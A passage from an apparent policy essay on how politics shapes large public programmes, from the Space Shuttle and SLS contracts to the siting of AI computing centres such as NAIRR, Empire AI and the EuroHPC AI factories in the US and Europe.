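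Nixon told Fletcher and Low that the country would have to build the Shuttle even if it was a bad investment, because space flight was here to stay. But Heppenheimer points out that an enlarged older Gemini capsule, launched occasionally on a Titan rocket, could have kept astronauts flying and employed some aerospace workers for much less money.

Prestige is harder to separate from the influence of jobs and contractors. Nixon cared about prestige in technology. According to Ehrlichman, he was troubled by the thought of the French president arriving at a conference in a supersonic airliner. He cared less about space. In 1971 he told an adviser, "I don't give a damn about space," and he slept through the launch of Apollo 15. He was probably unwilling to be the president who ended human spaceflight because of prestige, but he probably didn't favor a particular vehicle for that reason.

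Military needs explain the Shuttle's size better than jobs do. The Air Force wanted a 60-foot payload bay for its satellites and an orbiter able to glide 1,100 nautical miles to either side of its path. It paid for none of the development, though it agreed to spend $500 million on its own launch site in California.

The military's requirements may also have been less firm than they appeared. In October 1971 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told Fletcher at lunch that the gliding requirement might be artificial, and they agreed that the payload weight was somewhat arbitrary. Fletcher did not tell this to the OMB officials he was bargaining with. NASA wanted a wide bay for its own purposes, chiefly to carry parts of a future space station, so it gained by presenting the military's needs as firm.

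The two historians disagree most about economics. NASA had hired Mathematica, a consulting firm, to calculate whether savings on launches and satellites would repay the Shuttle's development. Logsdon thinks the economic arguments were not a factor in the final decision. Heppenheimer agrees that the Mathematica study had little influence, because a panel of the president's science advisers largely refuted it and OMB rejected it. But he thinks the key to the decision was still the prospect of cheap, routine flight, based on advances in engines, heat shields and automatic fault-checking.

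Heppenheimer's own evidence suggests the study may have mattered more than either historian allows. Two NASA officials recalled that Shultz telephoned Oskar Morgenstern, the economist at Mathematica, before settling on the full-size Shuttle, and one of them said the call came in the middle of the January 3 meeting. They seem to have heard about the call from Fletcher and Low, but Low's note on the meeting doesn't mention it. If the story is true, the study may have helped Shultz choose among Shuttle designs, even if it hadn't persuaded anyone to build a Shuttle.

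### What NASA promised and what the Shuttle did

Early promises about the shuttle were extravagant. In 1969 George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, set a goal of $20 to $50 per pound carried to orbit, compared with about $1,000 on the Saturn V. According to Heppenheimer, Lockheed engineer Max Hunter talked of 95 flights a year at $350,000 each. By March 1972 NASA's estimate had risen to $10.4 million per flight, and its plans still assumed several dozen flights a year.

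The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, and never more than nine times in one year. The whole programme cost well over $1 billion per flight in 2010 dollars. NASA's estimate of $10.4 million per flight is about $55 million in the same dollars, but it excludes development. Adding the development cost forecast in 1972, spread over only 135 flights, raises the estimate to about $260 million per flight, which still leaves most of the gap.

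According to MIT Technology Review, NASA administrator Michael Griffin said in 2005 that the consensus was that the Shuttle had been "not the right path" from the beginning.

Technical optimism explains much of the gap, and it had some basis. The X-15 rocket plane had flown again after as little as six working days, and a test engine from the Saturn V had started 103 times without an overhaul. But the Shuttle's main engine had to work at more than three times that engine's pressure, and its heat-resistant tiles were unproven. NASA's record should also have been a warning, since a 1969 internal review found that the cost of its main automated spacecraft programmes had more than tripled on average.

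The budget limits also contributed. In October 1971 Alexander Flax, who chaired the science advisers' panel, warned that developing something so risky under a fixed budget ceiling did "not bode well for the future".

Distributive politics can explain little of the difference between the Shuttle's promised cost and its actual cost. It did not make the engines hard to maintain, and most of the evidence suggests that cost decided the choice of boosters and the award of the orbiter contract. Distributive politics may have had more effect later. NASA had hoped to save money by replacing much of the large ground crew with computers, but members of Congress with Shuttle workers in their districts had a reason to resist job cuts. The events of 1971 and 1972 can't show whether they did resist.

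Its larger effect was probably on the decision to go ahead. Logsdon calls the Shuttle a "policy mistake", largely because the White House accepted NASA's cost claims uncritically. OMB had warned Nixon that the estimates were too low. But Nixon wanted aerospace jobs in California and astronauts in orbit, so he had less reason to care whether each flight would cost $8 million or several times as much.

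## How Shuttle contractors and centres carried over into the Space Launch System

The Space Launch System, or SLS, is the rocket NASA uses to send astronauts towards the Moon. Its main engines and solid boosters come from the Shuttle, and the four engines on its first flight had made 25 Shuttle flights between them.

An incumbent contractor already has a programme's contracts, workforce and facilities when the government designs the programme's successor. The Shuttle's incumbents kept their work through two successors, Constellation and the Space Launch System (SLS). In 2006, while the Shuttle was still flying, NASA gave them contracts for Constellation, a plan to return to the Moon with new rockets called Ares and a capsule called Orion. The Obama administration ended Constellation in 2010, and Congress ordered NASA to build SLS.

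By then there was some evidence that keeping the Shuttle's workforce could be expensive. An outside safety panel judged that moving the Shuttle's budget and staff into Constellation had been unrealistic, had raised costs and had contributed to Constellation's cancellation. *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, cites the panel's view.

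### How the incumbents kept their work

Specialised factories and teams are hard to rebuild, so an incumbent can argue that the country needs to keep them busy. Congress accepted this argument in the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2010*. The act called it essential to the nation's economic well-being that the aerospace workforce "remain engaged in demanding, challenging, and exciting efforts". It also required NASA to retain skills in solid and liquid engines and "large diameter fuel tanks", all major components of the Shuttle.

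Keeping an existing contractor is also easier than replacing it, because a government that cancels a contract owes the firm termination costs and a new competition takes time. The act required NASA to extend or modify existing contracts "to the extent practicable", partly to limit termination costs.

For example, NASA awarded the booster contract in April 2006, at about $1.8 billion, for the single booster of an Ares rocket. In 2011 NASA modified it to cover pairs of longer boosters for SLS, and by October 2022 its value had reached $4.4 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. Northrop Grumman holds the contract because it bought the successor to Thiokol, the firm that won the disputed Shuttle award in 1973. A follow-on contract runs to the end of 2031.

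Technical requirements can shut out companies that don't already hold contracts. Congress required a rocket that could lift at least 70 tons into low orbit without an upper stage and at least 130 tons with one. No American rocket then on the market could lift even 30 tons. The act also told NASA to use parts derived from the Shuttle and Ares where practicable, and set a goal of having the core of the rocket ready by December 31, 2016. A company could perhaps have designed a new rocket that lifted 130 tons, but it was unlikely to do so in six years.

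The 130-ton figure now looks higher than the Moon missions needed. In February 2026 NASA dropped the larger versions of SLS it had planned as steps towards that capacity, and it still intends to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. Congress also had Mars in mind, which partly justifies the figure, but the same act required NASA to scale its new vehicles to "the minimum necessary" for missions in the Moon's vicinity.

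Incumbents also need legislators who can turn these arguments into law. In 2010 Bill Nelson of Florida chaired the Senate subcommittee on space, and David Vitter of Louisiana was its senior Republican. Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas was the senior Republican on the full Commerce Committee, and Richard Shelby of Alabama held the same position on the subcommittee that funds NASA. All four states had NASA sites that worked on the Shuttle.

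These seats fit the theory, but they don't show who wrote which clause, and senators from such states have good reason to seek them. The act's wording is a better clue. Most of its instructions to reuse old assets applied only where practicable. The order to finish the A-3 test stand, a half-built Constellation facility in Mississippi, had no such qualification, and the act contains no explanation of why SLS needed the stand.

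A stopgap spending law also helped keep the old contracts in force until NASA could modify them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of NASA* points out that NASA had to continue its previous human spaceflight programme in early fiscal 2011, although the October act had already authorized a new one.

| Part of the work | Firm or NASA centre | Main location | Link to the Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
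| Solid boosters | Northrop Grumman | Utah | Same boosters, with a fifth segment added |
| Main engines | Aerojet Rocketdyne | California | 16 leftover engines, then new ones of the same type |
| Core stage | Boeing | Louisiana | Same NASA plant as the Shuttle's fuel tank |
| Programme management | Marshall Space Flight Center | Alabama | Managed the Shuttle's boosters, engines and tank |
| Launch | Kennedy Space Center | Florida | Same launch complex |

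Boeing replaced Lockheed Martin at the Louisiana plant, which built the Shuttle's tanks and now builds the SLS core stage. Lockheed Martin kept its work on Orion. A Louisiana senator would care much less about which company ran the plant than about whether it stayed open.

### What the audits found

NASA missed the act's goal by nearly six years. In 2014 it committed to a first launch by November 2018, and in 2020 it moved the date to November 2021. The rocket first flew, without a crew, in November 2022. By the end of that year NASA had spent $23.8 billion on it.

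Using Shuttle hardware was supposed to save time and money, but the NASA Office of Inspector General found that the booster and engine contracts had exceeded NASA's original projections by about $6 billion and more than six years. Updating the hardware and fitting it to new systems was much more complicated than NASA expected.

Most of this work was done under cost-plus contracts, in which the government pays the contractor's costs and a fee. The engine contract shows how weak the incentives could be. Aerojet Rocketdyne was supposed to adapt 16 Shuttle engines but finished only five. NASA still rated its performance "very good" and moved the other 11 engines to the firm's next contract, where the firm could earn fees on them again. The auditors questioned $19.8 million of the fees already paid. NASA accepted five of their eight recommendations in full and three in part, but disputed facts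 in the report without specifying which ones.

Congress gave the incumbents more work in 2015, when it directed NASA to design a more powerful upper stage. NASA added the stage to Boeing's existing core stage contract in 2017 for $962 million, with delivery due in March 2021. When NASA stopped the work in March 2026, its value had reached almost $2 billion and the contract no longer had a delivery date for the stage. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) projects that finishing the stage would have cost $3.7 billion.

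Bechtel, which had not built the Shuttle's hardware, also went over budget on the new launch tower that the larger rocket needed. Its contract grew from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion, proportionally much more than Boeing's. The contract was also cost-plus, and NASA had signed it before settling the design of the upper stage that the tower had to serve. Contract terms and unfinished designs therefore explain much of the waste, though politics may have contributed to the haste.

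The Orion capsule, the other large project inherited from Constellation, accounts for almost three quarters of the cumulative cost overruns on NASA's major projects in development, according to *NASA* (2026), an annual review by Congress's auditor, GAO. NASA has also yet to carry out some of GAO's earlier advice on making costs visible, GAO reports.

Estimates of the cost per launch vary because they cover different things. NASA's Office of Inspector General projected that each SLS rocket would cost $2.5 billion under a contract NASA planned to award without competition to a joint venture of Boeing and Northrop Grumman. NASA hoped to halve that figure, a goal the auditors called "highly unrealistic" (*Audit calls NASA's goal to reduce Artemis rocket costs 'highly unrealistic'*, 2023).

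Scott, of the inspector general's office, testified to Congress that each of the first four missions costs at least $4.2 billion, including Orion and the ground systems. The White House later wrote that "SLS alone costs $4 billion per launch" (quoted in Universe Today's *The White House Releases its 2026 Budget Request for NASA*), but that figure seems to cover the whole system, not just the rocket.

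Neither figure includes development costs. Scott said NASA had spent $42 billion developing the rocket, capsule and ground systems. If they fly only five times, that adds $8.4 billion to the cost of each flight, for a total of about $12.6 billion.

### District maps and job counts

A large contractor can easily use its supplier list to give every member of Congress a page on the payments and estimated jobs in their own district. To do this, it matches each supplier's address to a congressional district, adds up the payments and estimates the jobs.

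In 2007 NASA's exploration office published a web page that matched Constellation contracts to congressional districts and named each district's representative. An animated map showed each NASA centre's budget and how many civil servants and contractors it had. Cowing (2007), in *Subliminal Lobbying By ESMD?*, thought this was "a little too close to NASA facilitating public lobbying". Publishing the information is reasonable because taxpayers have a legitimate interest in where their money goes, but organising it by representative is mainly useful to people who want to write to Congress.

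A map like this can make a programme look more evenly spread than it is, because a district with one small parts order gets the same mark as a district with a rocket factory. The Super Collider's long list of contracts was misleading in the same way.

Counts of "supported" jobs usually include the contractor's own staff, workers at its suppliers, and people in shops and restaurants where those employees spend their wages. Suppose a rocket contract employs 1,000 people directly and supports another 1,500 jobs indirectly. The total of 2,500 does not account for what would happen without the contract. If Congress would otherwise have spent the same money on a space telescope that supported 2,300 jobs, the rocket would add only 200 jobs nationally.

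If Congress cut taxes instead, people would spend some of the money, which would also support jobs. Many of the engineers would find other work. Job counts can also be too high if a supplier reports its whole staff when the rocket is a small part of its business, or if two contractors count the same supplier.

The gap between supported and additional jobs is smaller in a recession, when fewer workers can find other jobs. More than 9 percent of American workers were unemployed in 2010, so the employment argument for SLS was stronger then than in later years. The gap is also smaller for a single town. Huntsville could lose most of its 2,500 jobs if the telescope went to Maryland, even if the country lost very few. A legislator from Alabama therefore has good reason to care about the number of supported jobs, but it is the wrong measure for judging whether the country should buy the rocket.

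### The attempt to end SLS in 2025

In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed to retire SLS and Orion after the third mission of Artemis, the programme that had replaced Constellation. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) requested $2.0 billion for SLS in fiscal 2026 and planned $1.8 billion for fiscal 2027, $600 million for fiscal 2028 and nothing after that.

Congress refused. A budget law that summer added almost $10 billion for NASA over several years, about 90 percent of it for human spaceflight, and required two more SLS flights, according to *Trump FY2027 NASA Budget Supports Moon Missions, But Cuts Everything Else*. The Senate Commerce Committee had drafted the NASA provisions. Its chair, Ted Cruz, represents Texas, and NASA runs Orion from Houston, so this looks much like 2010.

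Yet two of the main incumbents, Boeing and Northrop Grumman, lost work in February 2026, when NASA administrator Jared Isaacman dropped four projects. Boeing was building the new upper stage, and Northrop Grumman the living quarters of a planned space station near the Moon. The other two projects were the launch tower and an adapter for the larger rocket. Contracts for the four had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. None of the four had flown, whereas Congress had already paid for more flights of the existing rocket.

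SLS first launched a crew in April 2026, when Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and brought them back safely. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the next flight, a docking test with commercial lunar landers, is on track for mid-2027. NASA aims to land on the Moon in 2028, but in October it had not yet chosen between SpaceX and Blue Origin landers, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

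For fiscal 2027 the president requested $1.495 billion for SLS, 14 percent more than Congress enacted for fiscal 2026. The 2025 law provides another $1.025 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). The combined $2.52 billion is 40 percent more than the administration had planned for fiscal 2027 when it was trying to phase out the rocket. According to Alabama Daily News' *Trump proposes cuts to NASA funding, but maintains support for lunar missions*, the money would keep SLS and Orion flying through Artemis V while NASA develops commercial replacements.

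The main dispute over NASA's fiscal 2027 budget is now about science. The president requested $18.8 billion for the agency, while the House committee approved $24.4 billion in May and the Senate committee's November draft provides $24.9 billion. The Senate draft includes $7.43 billion for science, nearly twice the request for science (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). But it provides $8.3 billion for Artemis, slightly less than the $8.5 billion the president requested (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

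### Was it worth keeping the incumbents?

Defenders of SLS can argue first that it works. Both of its flights succeeded, and no other rocket has carried people beyond low orbit since 1972. NASA also needs it to land on the Moon before China, which may be ready within three years. Even Isaacman's plan would fly SLS more often, although in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026) he promised an end to programmes "too big to fail, too costly to succeed" and said NASA would no longer compromise its designs to suit a "lobby of suppliers".

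Political stability is also a benefit, because a Moon programme will never reach the Moon if every new president restarts it. SLS has lasted through the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations and into the second Trump one, while Constellation survived only four years. But the same political support would protect a bad design as well as a good one. NASA spent nine years on the upper stage before dropping it.

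The argument for keeping the workforce is the weakest of the three, because paying to keep a company in business evidently doesn't guarantee that its experienced workers stay. The Shuttle's suppliers kept their contracts, but NASA still had to pay Aerojet Rocketdyne to restart production of the main engine. A 2024 audit partly attributed the upper stage's problems to Boeing's inexperienced workforce, according to FLYING's *NASA Investigation Finds Boeing Hindering Americans' Return to Moon*. The stage's cost also rose because NASA maintained its workforce for longer than planned.

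None of this proves that a new design would have been cheaper. The auditors compared SLS with NASA's estimates, and a new rocket might have exceeded its estimates too. Congress and NASA seem to have sincerely believed in 2010 that Shuttle parts would save money. But they chose those parts without an open competition, so they never learned what the alternatives would have cost. They had much less excuse for not finding out by 2017, when the rocket had missed its first deadline and NASA added the upper stage to Boeing's contract.

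## Where public AI computing is placed, in the United States and Europe

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) gave legislators factories and test stands to defend. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which provides American researchers with access to AI computing, gives legislators much less to defend, because it mostly allocates time on machines that universities, government laboratories and companies already own. State and European programmes more often buy a machine and choose where to install it, so they are a better test of whether politics decides the location.

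### How NAIRR allocates computing

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers apply for computing time. A researcher submits a proposal of less than three pages, explaining the goal, how much computing the work needs and whether the team can start at once. At least two reviewers judge it, in rounds held about once a month. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies resources then matches the successful proposals to machines, and may offer less time than the researcher requested or a different machine. The team has 12 months to use its allocation.

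The reviewers consider factors such as feasibility, need and the team's experience. The only location requirement is that users work through an eligible organisation in the United States. A member of Congress could still write in support of a local applicant but would gain little, because the winner gets months of processor time, often on a machine in another state, and the district gets no building or construction work.

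The machines are in few places. The list that Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 includes 1,360 NVIDIA H100-generation processors at five federally supported university centres. Texas had 608 of them and Illinois 456, nearly four fifths of the total. Companies also contribute cloud time and access to AI models, but they can withdraw these contributions. Amazon, Google and NVIDIA had all paused their cloud offers by that January.

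NAIRR's supporters emphasise its reach. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states used the pilot in its first two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects. Having users in every state is weak evidence of either fairness or political steering, because a state with one small class using the pilot counts as much as California. Wyoming has about 0.17 percent of the US population, so we would expect one or two of 900 teams to be there even if nobody considered location.

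### What a host can still win

NAIRR pays some institutions to run its services. In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to lead an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award averages $7 million a year, though some reports wrongly give the full $35 million as a yearly sum. It pays for an online portal, training, user support and coordination between suppliers.

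The money comes from NSF's normal appropriations because Congress has not authorized a full NAIRR, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. The fiscal 2026 spending bill that the House passed included a separate $30 million for NAIRR, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, which was published by an advocacy group that had lobbied for the increase. Divided equally among the 435 House districts, that would be about $69,000 each.

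Existing expertise is a good explanation for the choice of San Diego and Texas. Both centres already supplied NAIRR with machines, and the Texas centre has built portals for national computing systems for more than two decades. They are also in the two states with the most House members, but large states tend to have large computing centres. Only the reviewers' scores for the losing bids could show whether politics affected the choice.

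The two centres will have an advantage in any later competition because they will already have the staff, the portal and the contacts with users. FedScoop reports that NSF's terms also let the winner take on more duties later, depending on its performance and available funding. The winner could therefore grow without winning a second competition, although the sums are tiny compared with those for SLS.

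Hosts of older machines receive money too. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center says it got just under $4 million from NSF to keep its Bridges-2 machine running for two more years, to September 2027.

NSF's largest computing project, a facility in Texas, is funded outside NAIRR's own budget. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* puts its total cost at $457.45 million, about 13 times the operations centre award. The facility will house Horizon, which the university expects to be the country's largest academic supercomputer. The Daily Texan (2026) reports that the project had received $247 million by February 2026 and that NSF would provide $72 million in fiscal 2026. NSF first invited proposals in fiscal 2017, well before the current enthusiasm for AI, and the Texas centre had already run several of the agency's biggest machines. That record is enough to explain the choice, though a project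 of this size also gives Texas legislators a reason to defend its funding.

A newer NSF programme spreads its money geographically by allowing only one award per state or multi-state region. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) offers about $100 million for roughly ten hubs. Each hub would typically get $4 million to $12 million over five years for staff, training and coordination. NSF will not pay for any computing, so the consortium behind each hub has to find that money from universities, companies, charities or its state government.

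The one-per-state rule resembles the regional quotas that help programmes win votes in Congress. The programme could also reach more states over time, since NSF plans further rounds every November and expects to make ten awards in each. But rich states should do well, because the matching requirement makes a consortium show that it has the computing or is acquiring it, and NSF expects to give more to hubs with more resources and more users. EPSCoR, by contrast, reserves money for states that win little research funding.

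NSF has plausible non-political reasons for the hubs. Access to AI computing is very uneven, and a small federal grant may persuade others to pay for machines. NSF says NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the organisations that intend to support participants, and these suppliers have a commercial reason to help. Universities in the same state have to agree on a single hub before they apply, so the contest over who hosts the machine will often happen in a state capital or between university presidents.

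### The bills to make NAIRR permanent

Two House texts from June 2026 would write NAIRR into law. The first is the CREATE AI Act, in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). The second is a section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

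| | CREATE AI Act (committee version) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | NSF director | NSF, with a steering group under the White House science office |
| Which companies may use it | Small businesses that have received federal funding | Start-ups, with or without federal funding |
| Preference by place | None | None |
| Preference by subject | None | AI safety, security and other public-interest topics |
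| Money | No sum authorized | No sum authorized; may accept private donations |

Both would admit universities and non-profit institutions generally, with no preference for small or poorly equipped ones.

The committee approved the CREATE AI Act by 29 votes to 0. The bill assigns no sites and spends no money, so members had little reason to oppose it, and the vote is weak evidence of universalism. Appropriators face a harder choice when they have to take the money from something else, and they could also add regional conditions then. LegiScan's *US HB2385* shows no further action on the bill by September 2026.

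The draft would give the White House more direct control. The head of its science office would chair the steering group, appoint its members and review the membership every year. The group would approve NAIRR's operating plan and help choose and fund the suppliers of computing. A president who wanted to favour certain universities could do so more easily through this group than through NSF's reviewers, although the president also appoints the NSF director.

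The preference for safety research is not very firm. The draft would reserve a "significant percentage" of computing for projects on AI safety, security or other topics in the public interest, and rank those projects first when demand exceeds supply. But it gives no figure, and a programme could probably meet the requirement with medical research alone. Hegde's study of NIH also suggests that a rule about research subjects can help particular places, if legislators push for topics in which their own universities are strong.

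NAIRR is a small part of this draft, which would also override many state AI laws, Roll Call reports. Evans's account of vote-buying suggests that computing for universities could help win support for the draft's disputed parts. But NAIRR has so little money attached that it would not win many votes, and the disputed parts could instead cause NAIRR to fail. Obernolte also sponsors a third bill with provisions on research infrastructure, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

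### New York and California

New York's Empire AI is the clearest American case of a politician choosing a site. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024 as a computing centre at the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York. Hochul comes from Buffalo and once represented the area in Congress.

Public and private backers have committed over $500 million to the programme, including up to $340 million in state capital funding, according to CNYBJ, a central New York business newspaper. The Simons Foundation, a research charity, supported the first machine. When the consortium expanded in 2025, Hochul proposed another $90 million in state capital funding, with $50 million from the new members and $25 million from SUNY over ten years, according to Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025).

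Researchers at the ten member institutions can use the machines. Of the eight private members, four are in New York City and four are upstate. By mid-2025 the consortium had more than 250 researchers and 85 projects on the system, according to Empire AI. The state has since widened access through SUNY's four university centres. Newsday reports that students at a community college on Long Island can use the Buffalo machine through Stony Brook University.

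Buffalo has advantages as a site. It is near the large hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls, land is much cheaper than in New York City, and the university already ran a research computing centre. But other members had at least as much expertise in AI, and cheap power is available elsewhere upstate. The partners were willing to contribute, but with the state paying about two thirds of the cost, a university might join even if it would have preferred another site.

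Hochul's home-town connection to Buffalo and her early choice of the city make political influence likely. That influence may not have added much cost, since researchers use the machine remotely and the programme concentrated its main systems in one city. The second machine, Empire AI Beta, cost $40 million and has 11 times the first one's capacity for training AI models, according to UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026). Showing that politics wasted money would require comparing costs with another site.

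As host, the University at Buffalo also gained influence over the permanent centre. It ran the call for proposals on the consortium's behalf, SUNY reports, and the centre is being built on its North Campus. Some AI computing has also gone elsewhere in the state. In October 2024 Hochul unveiled a separate $16.5 million AI supercomputer at the University at Albany, according to WGY's *New York Governor Unveils $16.5M AI Supercomputer at UAlbany* (2024).

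Empire AI is well placed to win federal money. SUNY describes it as the kind of programme NSF is "looking to replicate" with its hubs. If a New York consortium wins, the governor's choice of site will have helped the state succeed in a merit-reviewed competition two years later.

California has so far legislated only for the planning of CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. SB 53, the AI safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, creates a 14-member consortium of academics, labour representatives and other experts to design the cluster, with a report due by January 1, 2027. As enacted, these provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

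The law requires the consortium to try to establish CalCompute within the University of California, but names no campus. The university's expertise would justify this preference, since it runs the San Diego centre that leads NAIRR's operations. The preference still favours one institution, so Stanford is not the natural host. The consortium has to work out who would pay and who could use the cluster. If the university becomes the host, its ten campuses will give legislators from many parts of the state a reason to support the plan, at least until a campus is chosen.

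### Europe's matching money

The European Union has built a much more dispersed system. Its AI factories are centres that combine an AI supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, chose seven factories in December 2024, six in March 2025 and six in October 2025, for a total of 19 in 16 of the 27 member states. In October 2025 it also chose 13 "antennas", smaller centres that give users remote access to a factory's machine. Seven of the antennas were in EU countries without a factory.

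These numbers are consistent with universalism, but the EU's funding rules could also explain them. The EU pays up to half the cost of an AI factory's supercomputer, and the host country and its partners must pay the rest. This means a country that won't pay can't host one, however good its scientists are. The EU receives machine time in proportion to what it pays and offers that time to users across Europe, including those in countries without a machine.

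Matching requirements also weaken the common-pool problem. In the earlier example of ten computing centres, legislators whose districts paid a tenth of any extra cost asked for 9.5 units instead of 5. If the host had to pay half the cost and a tenth of the other half, it would bear 55 percent and ask for 7.25 units. That is still more than 5, but it avoids much of the waste.

Most individual sites have good technical explanations. Finland's LUMI supercomputer is in Kajaani, a small northern town that lost its paper mill in 2008. The old mill site has plentiful hydropower, a strong grid connection and a cold climate, and about ten countries agreed to share the machine, though regional policy might also help explain the choice. In Germany, the JUPITER supercomputer went to Jülich, which already had one of Europe's leading computing centres. The EU paid half of the €500 million cost, and the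 federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. By offering €125 million, the state helped choose the site, much as Texas did when it offered a billion dollars for the Super Collider.

Expertise and power explain the number of factories less well. Europe had good reasons to start with several, including the need to serve users in many languages and industries. The jump from 7 to 19 within a year is harder to justify by computing needs alone, and it resembles the growth of American highway projects. Some of the increase reflects when each government secured its share of the funding.

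Gigafactories would be far larger, with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and could be built in only some places. When the European Commission asked for expressions of interest in 2025, it received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. Under the funding rules it proposed that July, the EU would pay at most 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and the member states involved would pay at least as much. Private investors would pay most of the rest. They will care about electricity prices, grid connections and customers, which should limit politicians' influence over where the sites go. But the matching rule may still favour rich countries, because governments with more money to offer can attract investors to less suitable locations.

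The European Space Agency, which is separate from the EU, spreads work among countries by an explicit rule called geographic return. A country's ratio is its share of the agency's contracts divided by its share of the contributions, and the agency tries to keep every country's ratio close to 1. If a country contributes €200 million to a €1 billion programme and its firms win €180 million of the €1 billion in contracts, its ratio is 0.9.

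A country that gets back about what it pays has little reason to ask for oversized projects at others' expense, and more reason to contribute, since the money will support firms at home. But the agency may have to pass over a cheaper bidder in a country that has already had its share, or divide a job among more firms than it needs. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing out the rule because it fragments the industry. EuroHPC has no such rule for contracts, so a host country's money can buy American processors. Instead, EuroHPC gives those who paid a share of machine time, which is much easier to divide than the manufacture of a rocket.

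### Edinburgh and the British growth zones

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh for a national exascale supercomputer, able to do a billion billion calculations per second. Labour won the election the following July, and in August 2024 the new government shelved the £800 million project, saying its predecessor had promised money it did not have. It also dropped £500 million for AI computing elsewhere. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. In June 2025 the government revived the project with up to £750 million.

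Electoral politics can explain the revival, which came eleven months before elections to the Scottish Parliament. It doesn't explain the cancellation well, because Labour had just won 37 of Scotland's 57 seats in the UK Parliament and would have wanted to keep them. The revival's timing also has an ordinary explanation, since the government announced it in a multi-year spending review, when departments normally get money for large projects.

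Politics seems to have mattered less to the choice of city. Two governments of different parties chose Edinburgh, which has run national supercomputers since the 1990s and by 2025 had a nearly new building with the necessary power. The building gave Edinburgh an incumbent's advantage, but it also saved money. Co-funding explains little of the choice, since the national government was to pay for nearly all of the machine.

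For its AI Growth Zones, the British government chooses areas where private data centres get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. The main benefit the government provides is permission to build. It named the first zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025. Culham is the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority and had a large power connection for a fusion experiment that had recently closed. Later zones went to north-east England, north and south Wales, and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

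Most of these are former industrial areas, and several are important to Labour. The government also announced the Welsh and Scottish zones in the six months or so before elections there. But it asked applicants to show that a site could get at least 500 megawatts by 2030, which favours the sites of old power stations and heavy industry. It also said it wanted to help places that had lost industry. The locations of the winning sites therefore can't separate electoral motives from power supply. Comparing them with rejected sites that had similar grid connections would be a better test.

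### One large machine or ten small ones

The costs of NSF's Texas facility and Empire AI Beta roughly show the sums at stake in splitting a programme. A budget of $450 million would nearly cover the Texas facility, and a tenth of that budget, $45 million, would be slightly more than Beta cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that every site, whatever its size, needs $10 million for basic staff, security and a grid connection, and that each processor costs $50,000, including its share of the building, cooling and network.

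| | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs ($ million) | 10 | 100 |
| Left for processors ($ million) | 440 | 350 |
| Processors in total | 8,800 | 7,000 |
| Processors in the largest machine | 8,800 | 700 |
| Time for a run of 264,000 processor-days | 30 days | 377 days at one site |
| Jobs of 64 processors running at once | 137 | 100 |

Splitting the budget reduces total computing by a fifth and leaves the largest machine with less than a tenth of the single machine's capacity. This most affects training large models from scratch. A run that would take the single machine a month would take one of the small ones more than a year, and the result might be out of date by then. Research on how training methods behave at large scale has the same problem, including safety research that needs many large models trained in slightly different ways.

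Using ten sites instead of one would have little effect on much other work. Researchers can adapt an existing open model, study its internal workings or test its behaviour on a few dozen processors or fewer, and teaching needs even fewer. The ten sites could run nearly three quarters as many of these research jobs as the single site. NAIRR's users mostly do work of this kind, judging by the short proposals and 12-month allocations.

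Ten sites could try to train one large model together, but their processors have to exchange updates during training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If each training step takes 10 seconds, sending updates after every step will slow training. Researchers have developed methods that exchange updates less often. Sending them once every 100 steps would add less than 2 percent to the running time, though the model may learn somewhat less from the same data.

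The best technical argument for splitting the machine across ten sites is that each site would need less electricity. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per processor, including cooling, the single machine needs about 13 megawatts and each smaller one needs about 1 megawatt. Many universities could supply the smaller amount without waiting years for a new grid connection. Ten sites would also give more users trained staff nearby, which would help colleges that have no computing specialists.

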